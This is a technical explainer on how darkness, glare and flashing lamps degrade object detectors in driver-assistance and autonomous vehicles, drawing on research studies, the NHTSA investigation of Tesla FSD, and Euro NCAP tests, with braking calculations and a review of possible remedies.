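A light sensor showed that one set of lamps flashed about 1.3 times per second, and the detectors' confidence fluctuated at the same rate, which is good evidence that the lamps caused the drops. The severity of the drops varied between sets of lamps. Faster R-CNN still gave the car a confidence above 0.9 in about 90% of frames with one blue set, but its confidence was below 0.4 in about 20% of frames with a blue and red set.

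Darkness generally widened the fluctuations. In the test at dusk with a car five metres away, Faster R-CNN's lowest score with the lights on was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness. Even the lower score would pass a threshold of 0.5, so darkness and flashing lights do not always cause a miss. Distance also mattered, as the same detector did not find the car in the worst frames at 3 and 30 metres. Slower shutter speeds widened the fluctuations too, which is a concern because cameras often lengthen their exposure at night.

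*PaniCar* also tested whether trackers would compensate for lost detections, running OC-SORT, DeepSORT and ByteTrack on Faster R-CNN's detections from a 60-second recording. The confidence signal fluctuated in the same way with and without a tracker, and according to the study, the trackers did not compensate.

This result does not show what a vehicle would do. The standard versions of these trackers keep a lost object in memory but typically output a box only when a new detection matches it, while a vehicle's tracker may output the predicted position during the gap. The test measured confidence and did not include planning software or brakes.

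The length of the gaps and the frame rate give a rough idea of whether a tracker will keep the car. At 1.3 flashes per second, one cycle lasts 0.77 seconds. Suppose the detector misses the car for half of each cycle, or 0.38 seconds. At 10 frames per second, that is about 4 misses in a row, so a tracker with a limit of 9 would keep the car. At 36 frames per second, it is about 14, so the same tracker would delete the car in every cycle.

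US authorities have investigated 16 crashes in which Teslas with the Autopilot assistance system engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. These crashes motivated the study, but its recordings do not show that flashing lights caused them. The recordings include images from a Tesla camera, but the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so they used open-source models trained on COCO. On a web page about an earlier version of the work, Feldman, Shams and colleagues write "We do not know" about whether the effect explains the crashes, and add that Teslas also used other sensors, such as radar. *PaniCar* also proposes a software remedy, but a manufacturer would first need to repeat the recordings with its own detector and tracker.

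### Why a lower mAP need not mean more collisions

Benchmark scores give the same weight to errors with very different consequences. Kaul and colleagues compare a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a vehicle 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either lowers recall by the same amount. Of the errors they examined on two driving datasets, 65 to 93% fell below the thresholds they had chosen for a critical error. Different thresholds would change these percentages, but much of any benchmark score probably concerns objects that the vehicle would not have to avoid.

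In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), Zhang, Lou and colleagues measured detection accuracy and driving safety in the same experiment. They used two detectors, DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, which estimate objects' 3D positions from a stereo camera, and passed the detections to planning software. For 600 real street scenes, the software planned a path to a point 15 metres away, either in the same lane or in a neighbouring one. They then checked whether the path hit a real object.

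The images contained deliberate attacks, not changes in light. Slightly altering every pixel lowered DSGN's average precision on the easiest objects from 70.94% to 21.99%, and stronger alterations brought it close to zero. Yet at a strength where precision was almost zero, the collision rate for changes to the right lane rose only from 1.7% to 3.6%, mainly because the attack made DSGN detect objects that did not exist, almost all of them beside the road, where the vehicle was not going to drive.

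Zhang and colleagues describe the change in safety as very small, which is generous. With about 500 planned paths, the rates correspond to roughly 9 collisions before the attack and 18 after it. The difference could be partly due to chance because the counts are so low, but a doubling of collisions would be serious on a real road.

The opposite also happened. A small printed pattern placed at random in the image lowered Stereo R-CNN's average precision only from 56.47% to 53.17%, but for vehicles staying in their lane, the share of scenes with a collision-free path fell from 95.3% to 80.1%. Most of this loss came from scenes in which the software found no path, presumably because the detector reported an object in the lane that wasn't there. The collision rate rose only from 1.1% to 1.4%.

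The experiment shows that precision and driving safety can diverge in either direction. It does not show how harmful a loss of precision at dusk would be, because changes in light often remove real objects instead of adding false ones. Each plan also used detections from a single moment, so the experiment could not include several misses in a row.

### Measuring whether the vehicle can still stop

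Three measures are more closely related to braking than mAP is: the longest run of missed frames, the distance at which the detector finds an object, and the stopping distance left at that moment. An engineer can calculate all three from recorded approaches if the recordings include the distance to each object.

To convert distance into braking, Kaul and colleagues calculate the constant deceleration that would just avoid a collision. For a stationary object, their equations reduce to

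a = v² / (2 · (R − v · t)),

where v is the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the delay before the brakes act. The table uses their delay of 0.3 seconds.

| Distance at detection | Braking needed at 30 km/h | Braking needed at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 m | 0.9 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |
| 30 m | 1.3 m/s² | 3.7 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.0 m/s² | 6.1 m/s² |
| 15 m | 2.8 m/s² | 8.9 m/s² |
| 10 m | 4.6 m/s² | 16.5 m/s² (not possible) |

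At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels 19 metres during 14 missed frames at 10 frames per second. If it should have detected a pedestrian at 40 metres but misses them for 14 frames, the deceleration it needs to stop in time rises from 2.7 to 5.9 m/s². This is a hard stop, but most cars can manage it on a dry road. If the same run of misses starts at 30 metres, the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

The remaining stopping distance expresses the same thing as a margin in metres. It is the distance to the object at detection minus the distance the vehicle needs to stop:

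margin = R − v · t − v² / (2a).

Here a is the vehicle's achievable deceleration. At 50 km/h, braking at 6 m/s², the vehicle needs 20.2 metres to stop. Detecting a pedestrian at 30 metres leaves a margin of 9.8 metres. Detection at 18 metres leaves a margin of −2.2 metres, and the vehicle hits the pedestrian at about 19 km/h. A small shortfall in distance can mean a considerable impact speed because the vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

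An assessor who looks only at the longest run of misses can misjudge the risk. Suppose two detectors each process 60 frames as a vehicle travels the last 50 metres towards a pedestrian at 30 km/h. Both miss the person in 18 consecutive frames, so they have the same recall and the same longest run. The first detector misses the person from the start and finds them at 35 metres. The second finds the person early, loses them at 25 metres and finds them again at 10. If the vehicle has not slowed down by the time the person is found, or found again, it needs to brake at about 1.1 m/s² with the first detector and 4.6 m/s² with the second.

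Kaul and colleagues give a real example of a long but fairly mild failure. The detector BEVFusion produced no matching detection for a vehicle directly ahead for about 16 seconds. The braking needed then peaked at 2.4 m/s² and fell to zero, because both vehicles slowed to a stop. They use this peak as their measure for missed objects, and it reflects distance and closing speed as well as the length of the gap.

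Other measures combine these properties into a single score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) penalises missed objects only in zones where a collision is possible, and accounts for the time to detection. A single score makes detectors easier to compare, but an engineer looking for a lighting failure also needs the separate distances and runs.

None of these measures accounts for how a vehicle reacts to what it detects. Kaul and colleagues say that theirs can find critical errors in recordings but can't replace tests in which the software controls the vehicle. In such a test, a vehicle that slows down at dusk may have enough margin despite late detections, while one that accelerates whenever the tracker drops an object may not.

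The engineer should repeat the same approach in different light and record both the detector's and the tracker's output. The report should give the lowest margin for each approach and the longest gap in the tracker's output after it first reports the object. If the detector's output has long gaps but the tracker's is continuous, the engineer should then check whether the predicted positions were right. As with brightness sweeps, claiming with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of approaches end with a negative margin requires 299 independent approaches, none of which ends with a negative margin.

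## What road investigations and vehicle tests show about light

Only a manufacturer can easily drive a production car towards an object hundreds of times and log what its detector reports. Everyone else must rely on what regulators, test organisations and the companies publish. This evidence comes from real vehicles in real light, but it mostly covers what the whole vehicle did, and a vehicle can brake late for reasons unrelated to its detector.

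### The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance system. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises, and it perceives the road with cameras alone. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four crashes in reduced visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) gives the results and closes that evaluation. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002, whose opening document has the same title. According to Transport Topics, a US trade newspaper, the upgrade could be the basis for a recall.

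| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Latest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | 9, plus 6 possibly related incidents to analyse |

One of the nine crashes, on a highway in Arizona on 28 November 2023, was fatal. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident, while sun glare impaired visibility. A Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged hit her at high speed. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled on undisclosed terms, so the evidence will not be examined at a public trial.

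The alleged defect concerns what NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, software meant to detect when camera images have become too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

An alert that late is almost useless. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop, so to avoid a stationary obstacle, the driver needs the alert at least 3.8 seconds before the car would reach it. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the conditions come into view, and then to warn the driver. It also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

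The same letter requests the greatest distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances would help a safety assessor work out whether the car could stop in time. For example, if glare cut the detection distance for a stationary car from 150 to 40 metres, a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h with a 0.3-second delay before braking would have to decelerate at 12.2 m/s² instead of 2.7 m/s². That is more than the physical limit of 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues use.

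### Strong glare and slight brightness shifts

The investigation concerns severe loss of visibility. The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle "cannot clear", such as fog, dust or light sources that prevent it from classifying objects or the road ahead properly. In a footnote, NHTSA adds that headlights may clear darkness and exposure compensation may deal with light entering the camera. The definition would therefore usually exclude a passing cloud or a slightly darker street.

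Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, NHTSA writes, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". If FSD lost a vehicle after detecting it, the failure resembles the disappearing detections described earlier. If it never detected the vehicle, the images may have been too poor from the start. The document doesn't give the number of crashes of each kind.

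Even if FSD had detected a vehicle and then lost it, that would not prove that a small brightness shift caused the loss. As a car drives into low sun, large parts of the image can saturate within a second, and fog can remove nearly all contrast. A detector that works at every gain from 0.5 to 1.5 could still fail in either case. The tracker might also have dropped the vehicle after a long run of missed detections, or matched it with the wrong box.

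To find out why the detector lost the vehicle, an engineer would need the frames from just before the loss, with the candidate boxes and their scores. NHTSA has asked for vehicle video with and without annotations, along with vehicle logs. With access to the detector, the engineer could rerun the original frames, reducing the glare in small steps to see when the missing vehicle reappears. If a gain of 0.97, which cuts brightness by 3%, brought it back, that would be good evidence that the vehicle's score had been borderline. If the pixels along the vehicle's outline had saturated, changing the brightness afterward would not recover the outline.

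Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles also don't give a failure rate, because calculating one would require the distance driven with FSD engaged in glare, fog or dust. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility. The count also leaves out the times when FSD lost track of a vehicle and the driver prevented a crash by braking. Crash records also have no matching drive in better light, unlike the *PaniCar* recordings, which show the same car with its lamps on and off.

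NHTSA believes the count may also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. This is a general problem with lighting failures. If a company finds glare crashes by searching for drives that its own software labelled as glare, it will miss the most relevant crashes, those in which the software failed to detect the glare.

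### Tesla's reply

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original and the updated system.

According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. The name suggests that the network uses raw sensor values instead of finished images. This would avoid losses from the tone curve and from rounding to 256 levels, but it could not restore detail in pixels that had saturated on the sensor. More than a year after the call, NHTSA was still asking Tesla for a technical description, the test results, a list of the software versions that use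 the capability, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. IT之家 reports that Tesla says it has updated its camera hardware and improved its software.

Tesla has been less cautious in public than in its replies to NHTSA. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, chief executive Elon Musk answered, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA quotes this and asks whether it is accurate. Drivers who believe it have less reason to watch the road closely when driving into low sun, so the statement affects safety even if the detector has not changed.

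The investigation was still open in October 2026 and has no published outcome so far. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests. Those eight include requests for details of each crash and for material on an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing.

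Outsiders may never see much of the evidence. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire response in an earlier round, so no public version exists. In November, Hill and Parkinson described the same problem with redacted federal crash records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026). A record that FSD was engaged does not establish that light played a part in a crash.

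### Grey kittens in Austin

Tesla also runs a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, and has repeatedly changed when the service stops for the night. In *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, Potter reports Musk's explanation, written on 3 October 2026, that the main remaining task was to keep the cars from hitting pets in poor light, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac".

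| Date | Closing time in Austin |
| --- | --- |
| June 2025 | Midnight |
| September 2025 | 2 a.m. |
| August 2026 | 10 p.m. |
| 3 October 2026 | 11 p.m. |
| By 17 October 2026 | Midnight |
| By 23 October 2026 | 1 a.m. |

The October changes come from two articles on a Brazilian technology site. *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reports the move to midnight, and *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026) reports the move to 1 a.m. In late October the limit was still in place, but three hours later than at the start of the month. Tesla's head of AI had said in early September that round-the-clock service would come in about a month.

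Musk's explanation is physically plausible. Suppose a grey kitten reflects 20% more light than the road. By day, a pixel might collect 10,000 photons from the road and 12,000 from the kitten, a difference of about 20 times the random variation in the count. At night, it might collect 100 and 120, a difference of only about twice the variation. A detector can average over many pixels when the kitten is close, but a distant kitten covers few pixels. Musk also claimed that ordinary cameras work very well at night if the AI does "the photon count". Counting photons more exactly helps if the camera would otherwise discard information, but it doesn't remove the random variation in how many photons arrive.

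The timetable fits the explanation less well. In early October, the sun sets in Austin at about 7:15 p.m., so cars that stopped at 10 p.m. had driven in the dark for more than two hours. A street is not much darker at midnight than at 10 p.m. Pets, traffic or drunk pedestrians may make the later hours riskier, but then darkness isn't the only reason for the limit. Tesla gave no official reason when it cut the hours in August, according to *特斯拉Robotaxi下月冲24小时* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The longer hours of 2025 aren't a fair comparison because a person sat in the front of the car then, as the Tesla news site Teslarati noted.

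The episode is still useful to an assessor because Tesla admitted that its cars might not avoid small, low-contrast animals in the dark, even though it had a commercial reason to run them all night. The admission is about poor performance in darkness and isn't evidence that a slight change in brightness makes the cars lose objects they had already detected. Tesla also gave no numbers with it, such as the distance at which a car detects a kitten under a street lamp. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the cars improved between 3 and 23 October or Tesla accepted more risk.

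A collision with an animal doesn't show that the car failed to detect it. IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点* (2026) mentions a Tesla robotaxi that hit a dog in September 2025 after it ran into the road, and a Waymo car, which has laser scanners as well as cameras, that killed a cat late one night. Either car might have detected the animal but had no time to stop.

A closing time is also a crude way to limit an operational design domain. In Austin, stopping at 10 p.m. allows less than two hours of driving after sunset in mid-August but about four and a half in December. A minimum light level in lux, or a list of streets with adequate lamps, would restrict driving in poor light more directly.

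### Euro NCAP's robustness layers

Controlled vehicle tests avoid some of these problems. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) rates the safety of new cars, including their automatic emergency braking. For 2026 it added "robustness layers", which are variations on its standard test scenarios. Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that a car might score well by day and do much worse at night, so the old score could mislead buyers.

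In the standard tests, each combination of speed and impact position has its own score. The manufacturer predicts how the car will perform, and testers check a random selection of the predictions on a track. The robustness layers then change the test conditions. Some vary the target's speed, path or starting position, or replace the robot driver with a person driving normally. The lighting layers add darkness at 1 lux, sun glare and headlight glare. Separate layers cover rain, fog, dirt and ice.

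These layers all count towards the same assessment, but they rest on different evidence. Layers that vary the target or the driver generally require a track test, whereas manufacturers can often satisfy the perception layers with data from public roads. Road data include real glare in real traffic, but nobody controls the sun's height, the distance to the object or the number of encounters. An assessor who receives road data should ask how the manufacturer found the glare encounters. If the manufacturer relied on its own software to recognise glare, it may have left out the worst encounters, as may have happened with Tesla's crashes.

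### What the camera and the radar reported at night

Perez and colleagues measured how much the layers affect the sensors. They fitted a saloon car with a current production-type camera behind the windscreen and a long-range radar in the front grille. Both sensors came with software that outputs a list of objects. Driving robots controlled the test car, and satellite positioning measured its distance to the target car to within 2 centimetres. They used only cars as targets, and darkness was the only lighting layer they tested.

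For each 10-metre band of distance, they calculated a detection rate by dividing the number of moments when the sensor reported the target by the number when it produced any output. This amounts to recall per frame. They compared the rates with those from the standard tests.

Darkness affected the camera far more than any other layer did. The camera detected the target less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately. Perez and colleagues call the loss at night "very significant". A change in the target's heading also lowered the camera's detection rate, but mainly at 100 to 150 metres. The radar performed about as well in the dark as by day, as expected of a sensor that emits its own radio waves.

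Part of the fall in the camera's detection rate may come from objects that it detected but put in the wrong position. The analysis discards a detection if its position is wrong by more than 5 metres and by more than 15% of the true distance. A car 100 metres away counts as missed if the camera places it 16 metres too far away. A single camera has to infer distance from the image, and it did so less accurately at night. A vehicle might still respond to a misplaced object, though perhaps too late.

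The opposite error also matters. If the camera places a target at 20 metres when it is 16 metres away, the analysis still counts a successful detection. At 50 km/h, the car needs to brake at 8.2 m/s² to stop in time, but its software would calculate that 6.1 m/s² is enough. Assessing the risk at night therefore requires the distance errors as well as the detection rate.

Perez and colleagues conclude that manufacturers can mostly meet the new requirements by adjusting the control software, without more accurate sensors. For detecting a car ahead, this conclusion is reasonable if the vehicle has a radar to make up for the camera. The tests don't support it for a vehicle with only cameras, or for a pedestrian in a dark coat, whom they did not include. One camera and one radar also can't represent all production cars. Because the camera's software is closed, the experiment cannot show whether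 its detector lacked candidate boxes at night or gave them low scores.

### What a pass or a fail reveals about the detector

Euro NCAP scores the complete vehicle and doesn't separate perception from control. Suppose a car approaches a stationary car at 50 km/h, once by day and once at 1 lux. Its camera detects the stationary car at 90 metres by day but only at 15 metres at 1 lux. Its radar detects it at 120 metres both times, so the car brakes using the radar and passes both tests. The results don't show that the camera lost 75 metres of detection distance. If the radar later fails to pick out a pedestrian in the dark, the car will depend on the camera, which may detect the pedestrian too late for the car to stop.

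A failed test can also have several causes. The detector may have missed the target, the software may have waited for the camera to confirm a radar detection, or the brakes may have acted late. A paired test, which repeats the same speed, path and target in different light, narrows these down. If the car repeatedly stops by day and hits the target at 1 lux, the light almost certainly caused the difference. The test engineer can then compare the logged output of the camera, the radar and the tracker to find where the delay began.

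A few passes in the dark are weak evidence, because a car that passes three independent runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level used earlier. Tests in daylight and at 1 lux also skip the light levels in between, so a car could pass both and still miss a barely detectable pedestrian at dusk. Finding such failures on a track would require repeated runs at closely spaced light levels.

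## Reducing lighting failures and checking the remedy

Engineers can respond to a lighting failure by retraining the detector, correcting its images, lowering its confidence threshold, putting more light on the road, adding another sensor, or slowing the vehicle when the light is outside the tested range. The right choice depends on how the detector lost the object. Retraining may raise the confidence score of a barely recognised pedestrian, but it can't restore an outline lost to saturation in the image. Any of these remedies can cause new failures, so each needs its own test.

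### Training on more kinds of light

Developers can train the detector on brightened or darkened copies of its training images. The labelled boxes remain valid because the objects don't move. If the network misses a person in a darkened copy, training adjusts its weights and biases to raise the score it gives that person. This training adds no delay during driving because the network stays the same size.

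Premakumara, Jalaian and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Object Detection Robustness*, tried this on four detectors that are now old. They artificially worsened the lighting in 20%, 50% or 70% of a set of COCO training images, retrained the detectors, and tested them on ExDark, a set of real photographs taken in poor light. The table compares the mAP after training with none of the images altered and with 70% altered.

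| Detector | Dark photographs, 0% | Dark photographs, 70% | Ordinary photographs, 0% | Ordinary photographs, 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DETR, larger network | 51.9% | 76.5% | 73.6% | 77.9% |
| DETR, smaller network | 48.3% | 66.9% | 62.4% | 67.6% |
| YOLOv4 | 49.5% | 62.5% | 71.5% | 72.5% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 32.5% | 56.7% | 64.5% | 69.5% |

The detectors improved by a large margin in the dark, 13 to 25 points, but they also improved by 1 to 5 points on ordinary photographs. The gain on ordinary photographs is more than one would expect from training on darkened images, so something else about the retraining may have contributed to both gains.

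Pettersen and Zhu used first failure coefficients to measure the effect of retraining. They tested a YOLOv5s detector that an autonomous racing team at Oxford Brookes University had trained to find the cones along a track and then retrained three times in succession. The first retraining added seven artificial weather and lighting effects and more orange cones, the second added more artificial images of orange cones in bad conditions, and the third added natural images of bad weather and light. Pettersen and Zhu tested all four versions on 100 track images.

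| Effect | Average coefficient before | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightening | 0.867 | 1.000 in all three versions |
| Sun flare | 0.650 | 0.925 in the best version |
| Shadow | 1.000 | 1.000 in all three versions |
| Snow | 0.724 | 0.697 in the best version |
| All seven effects | 0.839 | 0.896 in the best version |

Rain and darkening improved by only 0.02 to 0.05. The gains for brightening and flare account for the whole improvement in the overall average.

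The first retrained version had the highest average, and the two later versions scored slightly lower but still above the original. Pettersen and Zhu suggest this could be due to diminishing returns or to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new images changes weights that an earlier ability depended on. The evidence for forgetting is weak. In their first experiment, the snow coefficients had a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 100 images is uncertain by about 0.02, and the loss in snow was only 0.027. Still, an engineer should keep the earlier versions and test each new one in every condition, since further training did not improve robustness.

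The cone results are also a poor guide to pedestrian detection. Before any retraining for bad conditions, shadows never changed the cone detector's output, whereas the general YOLOv5s in the first experiment had a shadow coefficient of only 0.20. Brightly coloured cones are probably much easier to detect than pedestrians. Both the retraining and the test used artificial effects. If the same software produced the effects for both, the perfect score for brightening may be partly due to the detector having been trained on that software's output.

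Xu's results show diminishing returns more clearly. Adding daytime images that software had converted to a night style raised the night-time mAP by 6.1 points when the training set had no real night images, by 2.4 points when it had 5,000 and by 0.2 points when it had 20,000. With 5,000 real night images and the converted ones, the detector scored 44.3%, about the same as with 15,000 real night images and no converted ones (44.1%). Conversion could therefore save a team from collecting and labelling about 10,000 night images, but it adds almost nothing when the training set is already balanced between day and night. Some converted images contained artefacts, such as green noise in the sky.

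Retraining that helps a detector in one kind of light can seriously harm it in another. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, retraining YOLOv8x on a driving dataset raised its average precision in low light from 9.0% to 21.3%, but lowered it on overexposed frames from 37.8% to 23.8%, possibly because the training data contained few such frames. Overall average precision still rose from 14.6% to 27.1%, because 70% of the test frames were dark. An assessor who saw only the overall figure would miss the loss of more than a third of the detector's average precision in scenes with saturated skies, lamps or tunnel exits.

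### Correcting the image before detection

An engineer can leave the detector unchanged and put a correction program in front of it to remove flare, noise or darkness from each frame. *PaniCar* used videos of emergency vehicles to test four flare-removal programs that earlier studies had shown to improve picture quality. The delays for these programs are those on a desktop graphics card.

| Program | Average confidence, YOLOv3 | Average confidence, Faster R-CNN | Delay per frame |
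| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.50 | 0.63 | None |
| HTNN | 0.49 | 0.59 | 19 ms |
| ILFR | 0.50 | 0.44 | 167 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.30 | 0.57 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.51 | 0.57 | 70 ms |

None of the programs helped noticeably, and several made detection worse. Only the fastest could keep up with a camera that delivers a frame every 28 milliseconds.

*PaniCar* therefore proposes its own remedy, Caracetamol. A faster network removes the flare in about 5 milliseconds and passes the image to a copy of the detector, which the researchers retrained on BDD100K night images with artificial red or blue flashes added. The original detector still processes the uncorrected frame, and a final step combines both sets of detections, so the vehicle keeps everything the original detector finds.

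| Detector | Original | Flare removal only | Retraining only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv3 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| SSD | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Without retraining, the new flare remover did not raise the average confidence of any detector. Nearly all of Faster R-CNN's gain came from retraining, so a manufacturer with a similar detector could leave out the flare remover. YOLOv3 needed both the flare remover and retraining, and retraining alone made SSD worse. With a second set of artificial flashes, using both gave YOLOv3 an average confidence of only 0.48, so the benefit depends heavily on the choice of training images.

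YOLOv3's retrained branch would miss fewer cars than the original at a detection threshold of 0.5, but more at 0.8. Retraining raised the share of scores above 0.5 from 51% to 100%, but lowered the share above 0.8 from 24% to 7%.

The evaluation measured confidence but did not count false detections, which is an important gap because combining two detectors keeps the false detections of both. The timing of 26 milliseconds covers the flare remover and retrained YOLOv3 but omits the original detector, which needs another 21 milliseconds and must run either in parallel on additional hardware or afterwards. To check the remedy, an engineer should count missed and false detections on ordinary night drives as well as near emergency vehicles, with the complete system running on the vehicle's own computer.

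### Why a better-looking picture may not help

A common measure of picture quality, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares a corrected image with a clean one:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared error over all pixels. Suppose a program removes a veil of flare from a 1280 by 960 image and reduces the MSE from 400 to 100. The PSNR rises from 22.1 to 28.1 decibels, a clear improvement. Now suppose the program also smooths away a distant pedestrian, 10 pixels wide and 25 tall, with an error of 40 levels at each of those pixels. This adds only 0.33 to the MSE and lowers the PSNR by about 0.01 decibels. The picture gets almost the same quality score with or without the pedestrian.

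Where flare has saturated the pixels, a correction program has to fill them with something plausible, such as empty road. The corrected image may look good to a viewer but erase the last trace of a person. Even an accurate correction can leave unusually smooth surfaces or slightly altered edges that were absent from the detector's training data.

Brightening a dark image may make it easier for a person to see, but like raising the camera gain, it amplifies the noise along with the signal and gives the network no new information.

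### Lowering the threshold

Lowering the threshold requires no retraining or new equipment, but it produces more false detections, which an engineer should count separately for each step. The figures below are invented and describe a night test with 1,000 pedestrians.

| Threshold | Pedestrians found | False detections | Pedestrians regained by this step | False detections added | Added per pedestrian regained |
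| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 700 | 100 | | | |
| 0.40 | 760 | 160 | 60 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 820 | 460 | 60 | 300 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 850 | 1,960 | 30 | 1,500 | 50 |

Someone who would accept nine false alarms to avoid one miss should lower the threshold to 0.25 and no further. The average over the whole range is misleading because the last 30 pedestrians regained add 50 false detections each. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 regains 150 pedestrians and adds 1,860 false detections, or about 12 per pedestrian, which might seem acceptable to someone who would tolerate 20. Another 150 pedestrians stay missed at every threshold in the table, and some of them may have no usable candidate box.

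A confidence threshold chosen for one detector can't be relied on for another. In *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion*, 78% of an ordinary-camera detector's boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1 were correct, compared with 22% for an event-camera detector. An engineer therefore has to choose the threshold again after retraining or replacing a detector.

A tracker can use low-scoring boxes more selectively. ByteTrack, one of the trackers in *PaniCar*, first matches high-scoring boxes to known objects, then tries to match low-scoring boxes to the rest. This could keep track of a pedestrian whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.3 in the shadow of a bridge, without reporting every new box that scores 0.3. It can't help with a person the detector has never found, and it may keep tracking a false object for longer. A drive with the software in control would show whether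 a lower threshold causes needless braking.

### Putting more light on the road

Adding light helps because the camera collects more photons. In *ICanC*, Ma, Zhong and Shi (2025) demonstrated this with a small indoor robot that carried a camera, a laser scanner (lidar) and a torch. The camera's detector found 100% of pedestrians by day, 25% at night and 100% at night with the torch on. These percentages would fit a test with only eight pedestrians, so they confirm that light matters but don't give a reliable detection rate for cars.

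The system was meant to save energy by leaving the light off until the lidar found a danger. It treated an object as dangerous if the object was moving towards the robot and could reach it within a set reaction time. The reported recall of 72.73% and precision of 57.14% are consistent with the system missing 3 of 11 dangers and raising 6 false alarms in 35 test scenarios. In the three missed cases, the light would have stayed off when the camera needed it. The estimated saving for a 22-minute drive with LED headlights was about 7 watt-hours, enough to move a typical electric car roughly 50 metres, which is too little to justify the risk.

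A safer design would leave the normal headlights on and use the lidar to direct extra light at a possible pedestrian. Range is the main difficulty, because the light reaching a person falls with the square of the distance, so lighting a pedestrian at 60 metres as brightly as one at 30 takes four times the intensity. Strong beams can also dazzle other drivers and saturate the camera's image of reflective signs. Engineers can test the benefit by placing dummies in dark clothes at fixed distances and comparing detection with the extra light on and off. They should also place a second camera in the oncoming lane to measure the glare.

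### Adding another sensor

Some sensors depend much less on visible light than an ordinary camera does.

| Sensor | What it measures | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radar | Reflections of its own radio waves | Coarse outlines, so it may not separate a person from nearby objects |
| Lidar | Reflections of its own laser pulses | Fog, rain and snow scatter the pulses; higher cost than a camera |
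| Thermal camera | Heat radiation | Little contrast when the background is as warm as a person |
| Event camera | Changes in brightness at each pixel | Noise in the dark, flickering lamps, little signal without movement |

The most detailed comparison is for event cameras. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* used paired recordings in which both cameras had the same view. It also combined the two detectors without further training by pooling their boxes and removing duplicates.

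| Light | Ordinary camera | Event camera | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low light | 21.3% | 27.2% | 27.8% |
| Overexposed | 23.8% | 23.5% | 26.0% |
| Well lit | 39.7% | 42.0% | 44.7% |

These are average precisions for boxes with a confidence of at least 0.1. When the study kept every box, the event camera's lead in low light shrank from 5.9 to 3.2 points. The difference was larger for people. At a threshold of 0.3, the event camera's detector found 69% of those in low light, and the ordinary camera's found 38%. The figures fell to 30% and 3% for distant pedestrians, who appeared smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

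The study's counts also show that a second sensor provides less protection than the separate miss rates suggest. Of 37,790 objects in low light, the ordinary camera's detector missed 43%, the event camera's missed 27%, and both missed the same 25%. If the misses were independent, both would miss only about 11% of the objects. Small or partly hidden objects are hard for either sensor to detect, so an assessor who multiplies the two miss rates would underestimate the joint failure rate by more than half.

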